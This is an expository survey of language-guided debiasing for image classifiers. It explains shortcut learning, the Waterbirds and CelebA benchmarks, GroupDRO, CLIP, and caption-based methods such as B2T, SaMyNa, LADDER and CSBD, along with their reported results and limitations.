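# Language-guided debiasing of vision models: naming spurious attributes in text and training models not to rely on them

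## Shortcuts in image classifiers and why descriptions might help

Language-guided debiasing is a family of methods for stopping image classifiers from relying on the wrong properties of a picture. An image classifier is a model that gives each picture one label from a fixed set, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". It learns from labelled examples and can come to rely on anything that predicts the label in them, including properties unrelated to the label's meaning. Language-guided methods use captions, lists of tags or a language model to describe properties that might mislead the classifier. They check whether the classifier relies on these properties, then use the descriptions to change the training, the classifier or the images.

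A core feature is a property that defines the class, such as the shape of the bird. A spurious attribute correlates with the label but is not part of the definition, such as water in the background of seabird photos. A shortcut is a feature that the model uses and that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A person or a language model can easily list spurious attributes that the classifier ignores, so whether a given model uses one has to be tested.

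In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) explain why a network relies on one feature over another, such as the background over the bird, in terms of predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract it. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on synthetic pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. When both colours were right 90% of the time, the network relied more on the larger shape's colour. If the size difference was big enough, it did so even when that colour was the worse predictor. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be why networks so often rely on them.

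### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers in this field often use two datasets whose current versions come from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both.

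In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. Nobody deliberately introduced the correlation between gender and hair color. Only 6% of the blond celebrities are men (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026, *SAGE*). Being a man is strong evidence against blond hair, since 98% of the men are not blond, but being a woman is only weak evidence for it, since about a quarter of the women in the training set are blond.

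A group consists of all images that share a class and a value of the spurious attribute. Each dataset has four groups, and *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists their sizes.

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
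| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
| CelebA | Woman, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Man, blond | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. In *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023) report typical results for a classifier with ordinary training. On Waterbirds, its average accuracy is 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy is 62.6%. On CelebA, the figures are 94.9% and 47.7%.

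A model's average accuracy on Waterbirds can be high even when its worst-group accuracy is low, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, which make up 1.2% of that set, a 37.4% error rate there lowers the average by less than half a percentage point. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% by this measure, despite getting every image wrong in two of the four groups. Its unweighted accuracy on the balanced test images would be 50%.

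Baselines for ordinary training vary a good deal between papers. On Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues measured 90.8% accuracy on average and 73.2% in the worst group, while *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.1% and 69.1%. The lower averages probably come in part from averaging over the balanced test set without reweighting it. Training settings also matter. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% in the worst group from a network trained to convergence and 6.7% from one stopped after a single pass through the data. CelebA results are also subject to sampling noise, since the worst group has 180 test images and a standard error of nearly four points. The method of Luo and colleagues beats its closest rival without group labels on Waterbirds by 0.8 points, so a gain means little unless the baseline comes from the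 same set-up. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy appears across papers, and changing the architecture does not remove it. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports 90.8% and 67.1% on Waterbirds for a small vision transformer.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ training images. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the output is for an image $x$ with label $y$. Sorting the sum by group makes the trouble visible:

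$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}}=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,\hat L_g(\theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$ and $\hat L_g$ is their average loss. Waterbirds on land have a weight of only $56/4795$, so classifying them correctly lowers the overall loss very little.

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO) replaces the weighted sum by a maximum. It minimizes, over the parameters, the largest expected loss of any group:

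$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \hat L_g(\theta)$$

The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises one group's weight according to that group's current loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model's parameters in proportion to that group's new weight. Groups with high loss therefore get larger updates until their loss falls.

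GroupDRO can fail when a large network fits every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups and there is almost nothing left to reduce in the worst one. On CelebA, GroupDRO with standard settings reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy, the same as ordinary training. It improved on this only when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the data perfectly, by penalizing large parameters more heavily or by stopping training early. With both methods tuned, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for GroupDRO and 63.7% for ordinary training on Waterbirds, and 88.9% and 47.8% on CelebA. GroupDRO's average accuracy was lower than ordinary training's by 3.5 points on Waterbirds and 2.0 points on CelebA.

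The other difficulty, which language guidance tries to remove, is that the algorithm needs a group label as well as a class label for every training image, because it computes the loss of each group. The trained model doesn't need the group at test time. Waterbirds has group labels because Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds themselves, and CelebA includes a gender attribute. Ordinary datasets have no such labels, so someone would have to work out which attribute to annotate and then annotate every image.

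The labels do not have to be perfect, however. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling. GroupDRO over the resulting 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty. This is encouraging for methods that define groups with words, since a word will often match the real shortcut only roughly.

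### Models that connect images and words

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model trained on images and text together. The most used one here is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector (an embedding) in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained both on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. The measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

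$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. After training, the vector for a photograph of a gull should be closer to the vector for the text "a photo of a gull" than to the vector for "a photo of a truck".

This gives a classifier without any further training. One writes a sentence for each class, usually on the pattern "A photo of a {label}.", embeds the sentences, and gives each image the label whose sentence is closest. Such a zero-shot classifier, made from text alone, turns similarities into probabilities like this:

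$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_{\text{image}}(x),f_{\text{text}}(t_k))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(\cos(f_{\text{image}}(x),f_{\text{text}}(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

where $t_k$ is the sentence for class $k$ and $\tau$ is a constant fixed during training. On ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand kinds of object, the best CLIP model got 76.2% right this way without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

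CLIP is attractive for debiasing because the sentences need not name the classes. With "a photo of a bird in the forest" and "a photo of a bird on the ocean", it can sort the same pictures by background, which gives every image a rough group label with very little effort. However, Radford and colleagues found CLIP poor at counting objects and at recognizing tumours in tissue images. It is not free of shortcuts either. On Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues measured its zero-shot accuracy at 72.7% on average and 50.3% in the worst group.

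CLIP can only score sentences it is given, while captioners and taggers produce the words. A captioner describes an image in a sentence. *ClipCap* (2021), for instance, uses a small network to convert an image's CLIP embedding into a few vectors like those the language model GPT-2 uses for words, and GPT-2 then generates the caption from them. Details missing from the embedding can appear in the caption only as guesses.

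A tagger returns a list of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Recognize Anything Model (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, *Recognize Anything*, 2023) has 6,449 tags for objects, scenes, attributes and actions, or 4,585 after merging synonyms. Zhang and colleagues chose them largely from the most frequent words in 14 million sentences from image-text data. The vocabulary therefore favours what people mention about pictures, which may not be what a classifier picks up.

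### The identification problem

It would be simpler to skip the words and let an algorithm find the spurious feature in the training data. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that in general no algorithm can, if images and labels are all it has. Their example uses two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label $Y$, each either 0 or 1. In the training data the features relate to the label as follows:

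| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both features match the label | 0.6375 |
| Only $X_1$ matches | 0.1125 |
| Only $X_2$ matches | 0.2125 |
| Neither matches | 0.0375 |

One causal explanation for these numbers is that $X_1$ determines the label, with 25% noise, everywhere. $X_2$ is then a by-product of the label. It matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other, an average of 85%, and may match far less often in data from elsewhere. Multiplying these probabilities gives the table. For example, both features match the label with probability $0.75\times0.85=0.6375$.

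The other story swaps the roles. $X_2$ determines the label with 15% noise, and $X_1$ is the by-product, matching the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 70% in the other. The average is 75%, so the products are the same and the table is identical. But a different feature stays reliable in each story, so a model that suits one will fail under the other.

Lin and colleagues also tried this on two datasets of coloured handwritten digits. The stable feature was the digit's shape in one and its colour in the other. EIIL, which infers hidden subsets of the data from the behaviour of an initial, biased model, scored 67.2% on the test set when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. Ordinary training showed the opposite pattern, scoring 14.5% and 80.1%. A method given each image's subset did well on both, scoring 66.4% and 84.7%. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) relies on the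 same result to argue that finding shortcuts without side information is impossible in general.

Waterbirds illustrates this with photographs. The same 4,795 training images and labels could have come from an annotator who was labeling the scene, water or land, and got 5% of the labels wrong. The background would then be the core feature and the bird would be spurious, but no statistic of the images and labels could distinguish this dataset from the real one.

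Distinguishing a shortcut from the intended feature requires something beyond the training images and labels, such as a record of where or when each image was taken, human annotations, or an assumption built into the method. Luo and colleagues assume that images sharing a shortcut cluster together in CLIP's image space. They generate extra images for the small clusters and reach 89.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without naming the shortcut. Text descriptions are therefore one option among several, and they may be unnecessary on a benchmark with one conspicuous shortcut.

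Language supplies the missing knowledge because the meaning of a word like "waterbird" does not depend on the dataset. A person or language model given the words "waterbird" and "forest" can judge that a duck in a forest is still a waterbird. Radford and colleagues make the related point that a few example pictures fit many hypotheses, whereas a sentence can state the intended concept directly. The judgement is only as reliable as the person or model making it, and it covers only attributes that have been put into words.

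Language-guided debiasing has four steps. The first is to name candidate spurious attributes in words. Kim and colleagues, for example, caption the images that a classifier gets wrong and extract recurring keywords such as "forest" and "bamboo". The second is to test whether the model depends on a named attribute. Kim and colleagues compare how well each keyword matches the misclassified and the correctly classified images, while Alavi edits the attribute in the image and records how much the output changes. The third is to intervene, which can mean using the named attributes to infer group labels for GroupDRO, as Kim and colleagues did to reach 90.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, or to guide a change to the network, its embeddings or the images. The fourth is to measure worst-group accuracy on groups that people have labelled, preferably including groups for shortcuts that the method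 did not name, as in UrbanCars, a benchmark that contains two shortcuts at once.

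## Naming attributes from a classifier's mistakes

A classifier that relies on a shortcut makes recognizable mistakes. If it separates waterbirds from landbirds by the background, its errors will mostly be birds on backgrounds unusual for their class, and descriptions of those errors will repeatedly mention trees or the sea. Kim and colleagues automated this analysis in Bias-to-Text (B2T), so nobody has to guess the spurious attribute beforehand.

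The procedure needs a trained classifier and a validation set, meaning labelled images that the classifier did not train on. For each class, B2T collects the validation images that the classifier gets wrong and captions them with ClipCap. The YAKE algorithm then ranks the words and short phrases in the captions by statistics such as frequency and position. Kim and colleagues keep up to 20 keywords per class, each at most three words long. Captioning all 19,867 CelebA validation images took about half an hour on one graphics card, and extracting the keywords took five seconds.

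Most of the 20 keywords are of little use. For waterbirds that the classifier mistook for landbirds, the list includes "forest", "woods", "tree" and "branch", but also "bird", "person" and "area". Kim and colleagues rank the keywords by a score computed with CLIP, which provides a first test of whether the classifier relies on the attributes they name.

### What a keyword means

A keyword describes images on which the shortcut failed, so it names the opposite of what the model associates with the class. In CelebA, the classifier relies on "woman" to recognize blond hair. Captions of the blond celebrities it misses often contain "man", so "man" is the B2T keyword for the blond class.

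One can also read the keyword as a shortcut towards the wrong answer, with "man" counting as evidence for "not blond". This reading fits CelebA slightly better, where being a man is the stronger evidence, and is easier to apply when there are many classes. For example, the classifier mistook some of ImageNet's ants for bees, and one of the keywords for ants is "flower". A flower has no obvious opposite, but the classifier may well treat flowers as a sign of bees.

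The table lists some of the keywords that Kim and colleagues found. The last column shows the accuracy on those images of the class whose captions contain the keyword.

| Dataset | Class | Accuracy on the class | Keyword | Accuracy with the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond | 86.0% | man | 38.2% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird | 75.6% | forest | 61.5% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird | 89.9% | ocean | 44.4% |
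| ImageNet | Ant | 30.0% | flower | 20.9% |
| ImageNet | Horizontal bar | 70.8% | playground | 9.5% |
| Dollar Street | Wardrobe | 60.7% | cave | 0.0% |
| Dollar Street | Toilet seat | 46.0% | hole | 0.0% |

The last column exaggerates the effect of rare words. B2T picks its keywords from the captions of errors, so a word that occurs in only one or two captions can easily end up at 0%. "Great bird" is at 0% among the waterbirds, but the phrase is unlikely to name anything the classifier uses.

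Keywords can be indirect clues to what a photograph shows, as in Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from homes with very different incomes. The wardrobe keyword "cave" comes from the ClipCap caption "the cave is full of surprises", presumably produced because the room was dark and bare. "Hole" comes from the caption "the hole in the ground", which may be a fair description of a simple latrine. These keywords fit two explanations. A classifier trained on ImageNet could be relying on bright rooms and tiled bathrooms, or it could have seen too few wardrobes and toilets of this kind to recognize them.

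### What depends on the captioner

B2T can only return words that the captioner produces. ClipCap was trained on Conceptual Captions, a set of web captions in which many names were replaced with general categories. This is probably why "biological species" and "actor" appear so often in the B2T lists. ClipCap's captions also include details that the images don't show. One portrait's caption described a football player who "has been named the player of the year", and "player" became a keyword for misclassified blonds.

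Kim and colleagues also ran B2T with four other captioners: BLIP, BLIP-2, CoCa and LLaVA. Captioners can differ in their wording. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), whose later method *LADDER* also uses captions, report that on Waterbirds, ClipCap wrote of a "biological species in a bamboo forest" where BLIP described "a cardinal bird in a bamboo forest". Both captions still mention the background, which is what matters for finding this shortcut. The keyword extractor makes little difference either. Kim and colleagues replaced YAKE with a plain word count and with another algorithm, FRAKE, and still found "man", "forest" and "water".

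Ghosh and colleagues measured how the choice of captioner affects a classifier retrained using the discovered attributes. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% with BLIP, 91.6% with BLIP-2, 91.8% with ClipCap and 93.1% with GPT-4o, a much larger model. On CelebA, it ranged from 87.4% with ClipCap to 90.3% with GPT-4o, a difference not far outside the sampling error for the dataset's small worst group. An old, small captioner is therefore enough for these two benchmarks, where almost any caption mentions the shortcut.

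ClipCap's captions are not adequate for every kind of image. When Kim and colleagues tried B2T on chest X-rays and satellite images, the X-ray captions mentioned a "broken nose" and the satellite captions were as uninformative as "a city from the air". They conclude that such fields need a specialized captioner. Fluent captions of ordinary photographs can also mislead. For a set of misclassified portraits of women, B2T returned the keyword "native", which Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, cite as an incorrect explanation that could misdirect attempts to fix the model. They also object more broadly that the captioner describes only the pictures, so its output does not depend on how the classifier reached its answer.

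### Earlier methods with a fixed list of phrases

Two methods from 2022 also start from errors, but they choose descriptions from a list prepared in advance. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) convert every validation image to its CLIP embedding $z_i$ and sort the images into clusters, or slices, $S_j$. The clustering takes into account the true label $y_i$ and the predicted label $\hat y_i$ by maximizing

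$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Images in a slice should therefore look alike and share a type of error. A larger $\gamma$ gives more weight to the errors. To describe a slice, Domino averages the slice's image embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then returns the phrase whose text embedding has the largest dot product with the difference. The subtraction removes what is typical of the class, so a slice of waterbirds in forests should get the phrase "forest" rather than "bird".

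Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, each with a known slice of the data on which the model did badly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photograph slices that came from a spurious correlation, the correct name or a synonym ranked first among thousands of phrases 41.0% of the time and in the top ten 55.4% of the time.

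A simple baseline that sorted images by true and predicted class found these correlation slices more reliably than Domino's mixture-model clustering did. B2T sorts images much as the baseline does when it collects the errors of each class, so it may lose little by not clustering.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, fit a straight boundary instead. For each class they train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat surface, to tell the correctly classified images from the errors in CLIP's embedding space. The direction at right angles to the boundary is the "failure direction", along which images get harder for the model. They then compare a plain caption $r$, such as "a photo of a person", with more specific candidates $c$, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". Each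 candidate's score is how well the normalized difference

$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\|c-r\|}$$

lines up with the failure direction, where $c$ and $r$ stand for the embeddings of the captions. The difference isolates what the extra words contribute.

To test the method, Jain and colleagues trained a model to tell young from old faces on a version of CelebA in which most old people were men and most young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the data but 89% of the images that the method flagged as errors, and the best-matching captions reflected gender. They also tested the method without a spurious attribute, by taking groups of related classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and removing most images of one class in each group, such as beavers among the aquatic mammals. The caption for the rare class ranked first in 80% of the groups. The method described these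 errors well, but the result shows that a description can name something the model has rarely seen, which is a different problem from a shortcut and may need a different remedy.

A fixed list makes results easy to compare, but neither method can return a phrase that is missing from it. B2T takes its words from the images instead. Kim and colleagues compared how well the three methods pick out blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, and B2T did much better than the others. The comparison somewhat favours B2T because for that method they gave CLIP prompts written from suitable keywords, such as "a photo of a bird in a forest", so CLIP only had to recognize the background. Domino and the failure directions had to infer the groups from the pattern of errors.

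### The reproduction of B2T

El Kayouhi, Asma and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting B2T*, checked five claims of the original paper with its public code and their own reimplementations. They confirmed three: B2T can identify whether a word represents a bias, it can extract such words from the captions of misclassified images, and it outperforms other methods for discovering biases. They only partly confirmed a fourth, that adding the keywords to CLIP's prompts improves its zero-shot accuracy.

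They rejected the claim that B2T finds labelling errors in a dataset, because it failed to identify relevant ones. A plausible reason is that a keyword doesn't show whether the label or the models are wrong. "Bee" is among the keywords for ImageNet's ants, and images with this word in their captions could be bees mislabelled as ants, or ants that both the classifier and the captioner mistook for bees. The two models are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because the classifier in this experiment was CLIP and the captioner, ClipCap, also uses CLIP embeddings. Somebody has to look at the images to tell whether the labels are wrong.

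The reproduction confirms the claims that matter most for debiasing, and it covers both naming attributes from a classifier's errors and the comparison with earlier methods. It doesn't show how often the method would miss a shortcut, because the shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA are already known.

### Naming the shortcut itself

Reversing the keywords is awkward, and some have no clear opposite. *Say My Name* (SaMyNa; Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by grouping images by predicted class. The "waterbird" group combines images that the classifier correctly called waterbirds with images that it wrongly called waterbirds. An image of a landbird on the sea has the same water background as most waterbird images but shows a different type of bird, so whatever the two sets have in common is likely to be the shortcut.

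SaMyNa keeps ten representative correct images per class and has LLaVA-NeXT, a large captioner, describe these and the errors. Words that occur in at least 15% of a class's captions become candidates. A text encoder, Sentence-BERT, turns the captions into vectors, which SaMyNa averages for each predicted class $c$. Simplified, the calculation is

$$E(c)=\tfrac12\big(\bar e_{\text{correct}}(c)+\bar e_{\text{wrong}}(c)\big),\qquad E^*(c)=E(c)-\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C}E(k)$$

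where $\bar e$ is the average caption vector of each set and $C$ the number of classes. The wrong predictions get half the weight, however few they are. Subtracting the average over all classes removes what the whole dataset shares, such as "face" in CelebA. SaMyNa then ranks the candidates by their cosine similarity to $E^*(c)$ and drops words for the class itself.

On Waterbirds this gives "tree" and "forest" for landbirds and "sea" and "ocean" for waterbirds. On CelebA the top word for blond is "woman", with "makeup" and "lipstick" further down the list. Ciranni and colleagues also used a set of action photographs without group labels, which gave "cliff" and "rock" for "climbing" and several baseball words for "throwing".

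SaMyNa can also work without a validation set, by using the network's mistakes on its training images. A network usually ends up fitting even the unusual training images, but earlier in training it still gets many of them wrong. Ciranni and colleagues pick the point when it is most confidently wrong, measured as the predicted class's probability minus the true class's, averaged over the misclassified training images. On Waterbirds, that was the sixth of ten passes through the data.

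The words still need interpretation. When an ImageNet classifier confused nails with mushrooms, SaMyNa returned words such as "metal" and "rusted" for nails. Ciranni and colleagues judged these to be normal features of nails. They saw in the images that both objects often have a thin body with a bulge on top, and attributed the confusion to a lack of training examples. That explanation is reasonable, but it is based only on looking at the images, and they did not test whether the classifier depends on rust.

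LADDER compares correct and wrong predictions within the true class, and it works with whole sentences. Ghosh and colleagues first train a small projection $\pi$ that maps the classifier's internal representation $\Phi(x)$ of an image into the image space of a model like CLIP. For each class they then compute

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\big[\pi(\Phi(x))\mid\text{correct}\big]-\mathbb E\big[\pi(\Phi(x))\mid\text{wrong}\big]$$

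and retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences that best match this difference from a collection of captions or medical reports. The sentences describe what the correct images have and the wrong ones lack, so there is nothing to reverse. GPT-4o reads them and proposes hypotheses about the attributes on which the classifier depends, along with sentences for testing each one. LADDER scores every image against the test sentences and checks whether the error rate is at least ten percentage points higher where the attribute seems to be absent.

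Sentences can express relations that a list of keywords loses. In an artificial dataset, all images of one class had a yellow box to the left of a red box, and LADDER identified this arrangement as the shortcut. The language model also contributes background knowledge. For chest X-rays of pneumothorax (collapsed lung), the retrieved sentences often mentioned chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The classifier was right for about 98% of the patients LADDER labeled as having a tube and 31% of the others.

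The shortcut is probably real, since other researchers had described it before, but the 98% and 31% may overstate it. LADDER sorts patients by whether they have a tube using the classifier's own representation and sentences retrieved because they match the correct predictions, so some difference in accuracy would appear even if the sorting were poor. For a classifier trained in the ordinary way, Ghosh and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 60.3% on pneumothorax patients without tubes, nearly twice the 31%.

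LADDER can also use information that is not visible in the image. Ghosh and colleagues gave the language model the records accompanying a set of mammograms, and it proposed the patient's age as a possible factor. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or older and younger patients. This check used the recorded ages, so it avoids the problem with the chest tubes.

Zhao, Kumano and Yamasaki (2024), in *Language-guided Detection and Mitigation of Unknown Dataset Bias*, do without mistakes altogether. They caption all the training images with BLIP and ask GPT-4 for words that are unusually common in one class. Because GPT-4 also returns words such as "bird" that fit every class, they score each word $w$ by how much better it matches the images $X_c$ of one class than those of the other classes:

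$$s(w,c)=S(w,X_c)-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{k\neq c}S(w,X_k)$$

where $S$ is the average cosine similarity in CLIP's space. On Waterbirds the five best words for waterbirds are "beach", "lake", "water", "seagull" and "pond".

Zhao and colleagues present this list as cleaner than B2T's, which in their run included "dog" and "tail". But their lists also contain core features, such as "seagull" for waterbirds and "blonde hair" for blond people. A word specific to a class may be part of the class's definition, and the score does not separate such words from spurious ones. The score is also computed without a classifier, so it cannot show what a model has learned. When Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers with groups based on the two keyword lists, worst-group accuracies differed by less than two points on both benchmarks. Missing words may matter more than superfluous ones. Zhao and colleagues note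 that captioners rarely mention hair length, which makes a correlation between gender and hair length hard to find this way.

### The need for enough mistakes

B2T, Domino, failure directions and LADDER all need labelled validation images, because finding a classifier's mistakes requires the true labels. The validation set must also contain images for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If every waterbird in it is on water and every landbird is on land, a classifier that uses only the background makes no mistakes, so there are no misclassified images to caption.

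Waterbirds makes such mistakes easier to find because, as Konforti and colleagues point out, bird and background aren't correlated in its official validation set. With the proportions of the training set, the 1,199 validation images would include about 14 waterbirds on land. At the 62.6% worst-group accuracy that Kim and colleagues report for ordinary training, the classifier would get about five of them wrong, leaving a keyword extractor very little text. Konforti and colleagues think the official set leaks information about the groups, so they draw their validation images from the training set instead. CelebA is a fairer test of B2T because it is much larger. If its validation set has the same proportions as its training set, it includes about 170 blond men, and the classifier gets more than half of the images with "man" in the caption wrong.

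More accurate models leave fewer errors to analyze. Jain and colleagues wanted to find failure directions on CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten kinds of object, but their network made few errors because it was right 93% of the time. For their main experiment, they used a weaker network trained on a fifth of the data. Their findings therefore apply to that network, and the more accurate one may have different weaknesses. SaMyNa eases the shortage by using training errors, but it also needs some training images that contradict the shortcut.

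Even when there are many errors, the most frequent word may identify only part of the cause. *ViG-Bias* (2024) notes that B2T's keywords reflect only the dominant spurious feature of each class. Konforti and colleagues found an example on Waterbirds using a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named properties and then derives the class from them. The model classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly. In one group of errors, it had wrongly described landbirds as medium-sized, a property that belongs to waterbirds in about 94% of cases. A caption would mention the lake, but probably not the bird's size.

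When a classifier makes too few errors, one alternative is to generate images to which it assigns a high probability for a class. *UNBOX* (2026) does this using only the classifier's output probabilities. LLaVA lists five visual details for each such image, and the most frequent ones become candidate attributes. Naming them requires no labelled validation images or classifier mistakes. *UNBOX* then used these attributes to sort the Waterbirds training images into groups and reached 88.6% worst-group accuracy.

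## Naming attributes from the dataset or the class names

B2T and LADDER need a trained classifier that makes enough mistakes. Other methods name candidate attributes before training a classifier, using descriptions of the whole training set or only the class names. This is most useful when a shortcut never fails in the available data, which leaves no mistakes to analyze. If every waterbird were on water and every landbird on land, "water" would still appear in many waterbird captions and hardly any landbird captions.

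Without a classifier, however, these methods cannot show what a model has learned. An attribute is a shortcut only if it correlates with the class in the data, is not part of the class's definition, and is used by the model. Webbed feet correlate with the class "waterbird" but are not a shortcut, because they are part of what defines it. Water in the background meets the first two conditions, but it is a shortcut only for models that use it.

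*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, counts an attribute value $a$ as correlated if, for some label $y$,

$$P(Y=y\mid A=a)\neq P(Y=y)$$

and allows for a trained model to rely on only a subset of the correlated attributes. The condition is very broad. Webbed feet satisfy it, and in a finite dataset almost any attribute will satisfy it by a small margin. A practical method therefore has to measure how strong each correlation is and work out which of the correlated attributes are irrelevant to the class.

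### Phrases that occur together in captions

Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, look for correlations between the phrases in a dataset's captions. Their method, Common Sense Bias Discovery (CSBD), first extracts noun phrases, such as "The girl" and "a big smile" from "The girl has a big smile". A text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups phrases whose vectors are close together. Each cluster, such as one containing "beaming smile" and "wide smile", counts as one feature. An image has the feature if its caption contains any phrase in that cluster.

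For every pair of features, CSBD then computes the phi coefficient:

$$\phi=\frac{BN-FS}{\sqrt{(B+F)(S+N)(B+S)(F+N)}}$$

Here $B$ is the number of captions with both features, $N$ the number with neither, and $F$ and $S$ the numbers with only the first or only the second. The sums under the root are the row and column totals of a two-by-two table. The coefficient is 1 if the features always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Suppose 1,000 captions mention kites and people as follows:

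| | People | No people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kite | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| No kite | 288 | 692 | 980 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

$$\phi=\frac{12\cdot692-8\cdot288}{\sqrt{20\cdot980\cdot300\cdot700}}=\frac{6{,}000}{64{,}156}\approx0.094$$

People appear in 60% of the captions with a kite and only 29% of the others, but phi is low because kites are much rarer than people. Even if all 20 kite captions mentioned people, phi would be only 0.22. Ranking pairs by phi therefore favours features that are about equally common.

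In MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, the phi coefficient for kites and people is 0.102. According to the dataset's labels, 92.4% of the kite photographs include a person. A classifier trained to detect kites was right on 97.9% of the kite photographs with a person and 94.7% of those without. Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of a shortcut, but the difference is small and may arise because kites are harder to see in the photographs without people.

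They also tested several other pairs. The table compares the phi coefficients of five pairs with the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers. The groups are the four combinations of the target object and the other feature being present or absent, and the average weights them equally.

| Target | Other feature | Phi | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
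| Kite | People | 0.102 | 96.3% | 93.7% | 2.6 |
| Umbrella | People | 0.100 | 88.0% | 76.1% | 11.9 |
| Dog | Frisbee | 0.091 | 92.7% | 88.3% | 4.4 |
| Cat | Keyboard | 0.073 | 97.2% | 94.8% | 2.4 |
| Cat | Couch | 0.062 | 93.5% | 84.9% | 8.6 |

The phi coefficient is a poor guide to which correlations will hurt a classifier. Kites and umbrellas have almost the same correlation with people, but the gap is more than four times as large for umbrellas. Couches have the lowest phi coefficient in the table and the second-largest gap. Part of the mismatch may come from the training data, since Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier on a subset in which half the images showed the target, while phi describes the full set of captions. The coefficient also doesn't measure how easily a network can extract a feature.

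The coefficient also doesn't show which correlations are spurious. In the CelebA captions, "teeth visible" and "a smile" have a coefficient of 0.257, well above the figure for kites and people. Visible teeth are part of what a broad smile looks like, so a smile detector should be free to use them, whereas a kite detector should recognize a kite with nobody near it. No threshold could separate harmless pairs from spurious ones, because the difference depends on what the words mean. CSBD therefore has a person review the ranked list and choose which correlations to remove by reweighting the training images. Zhang and colleagues call this review optional, but without it the method could train a smile detector to ignore teeth.

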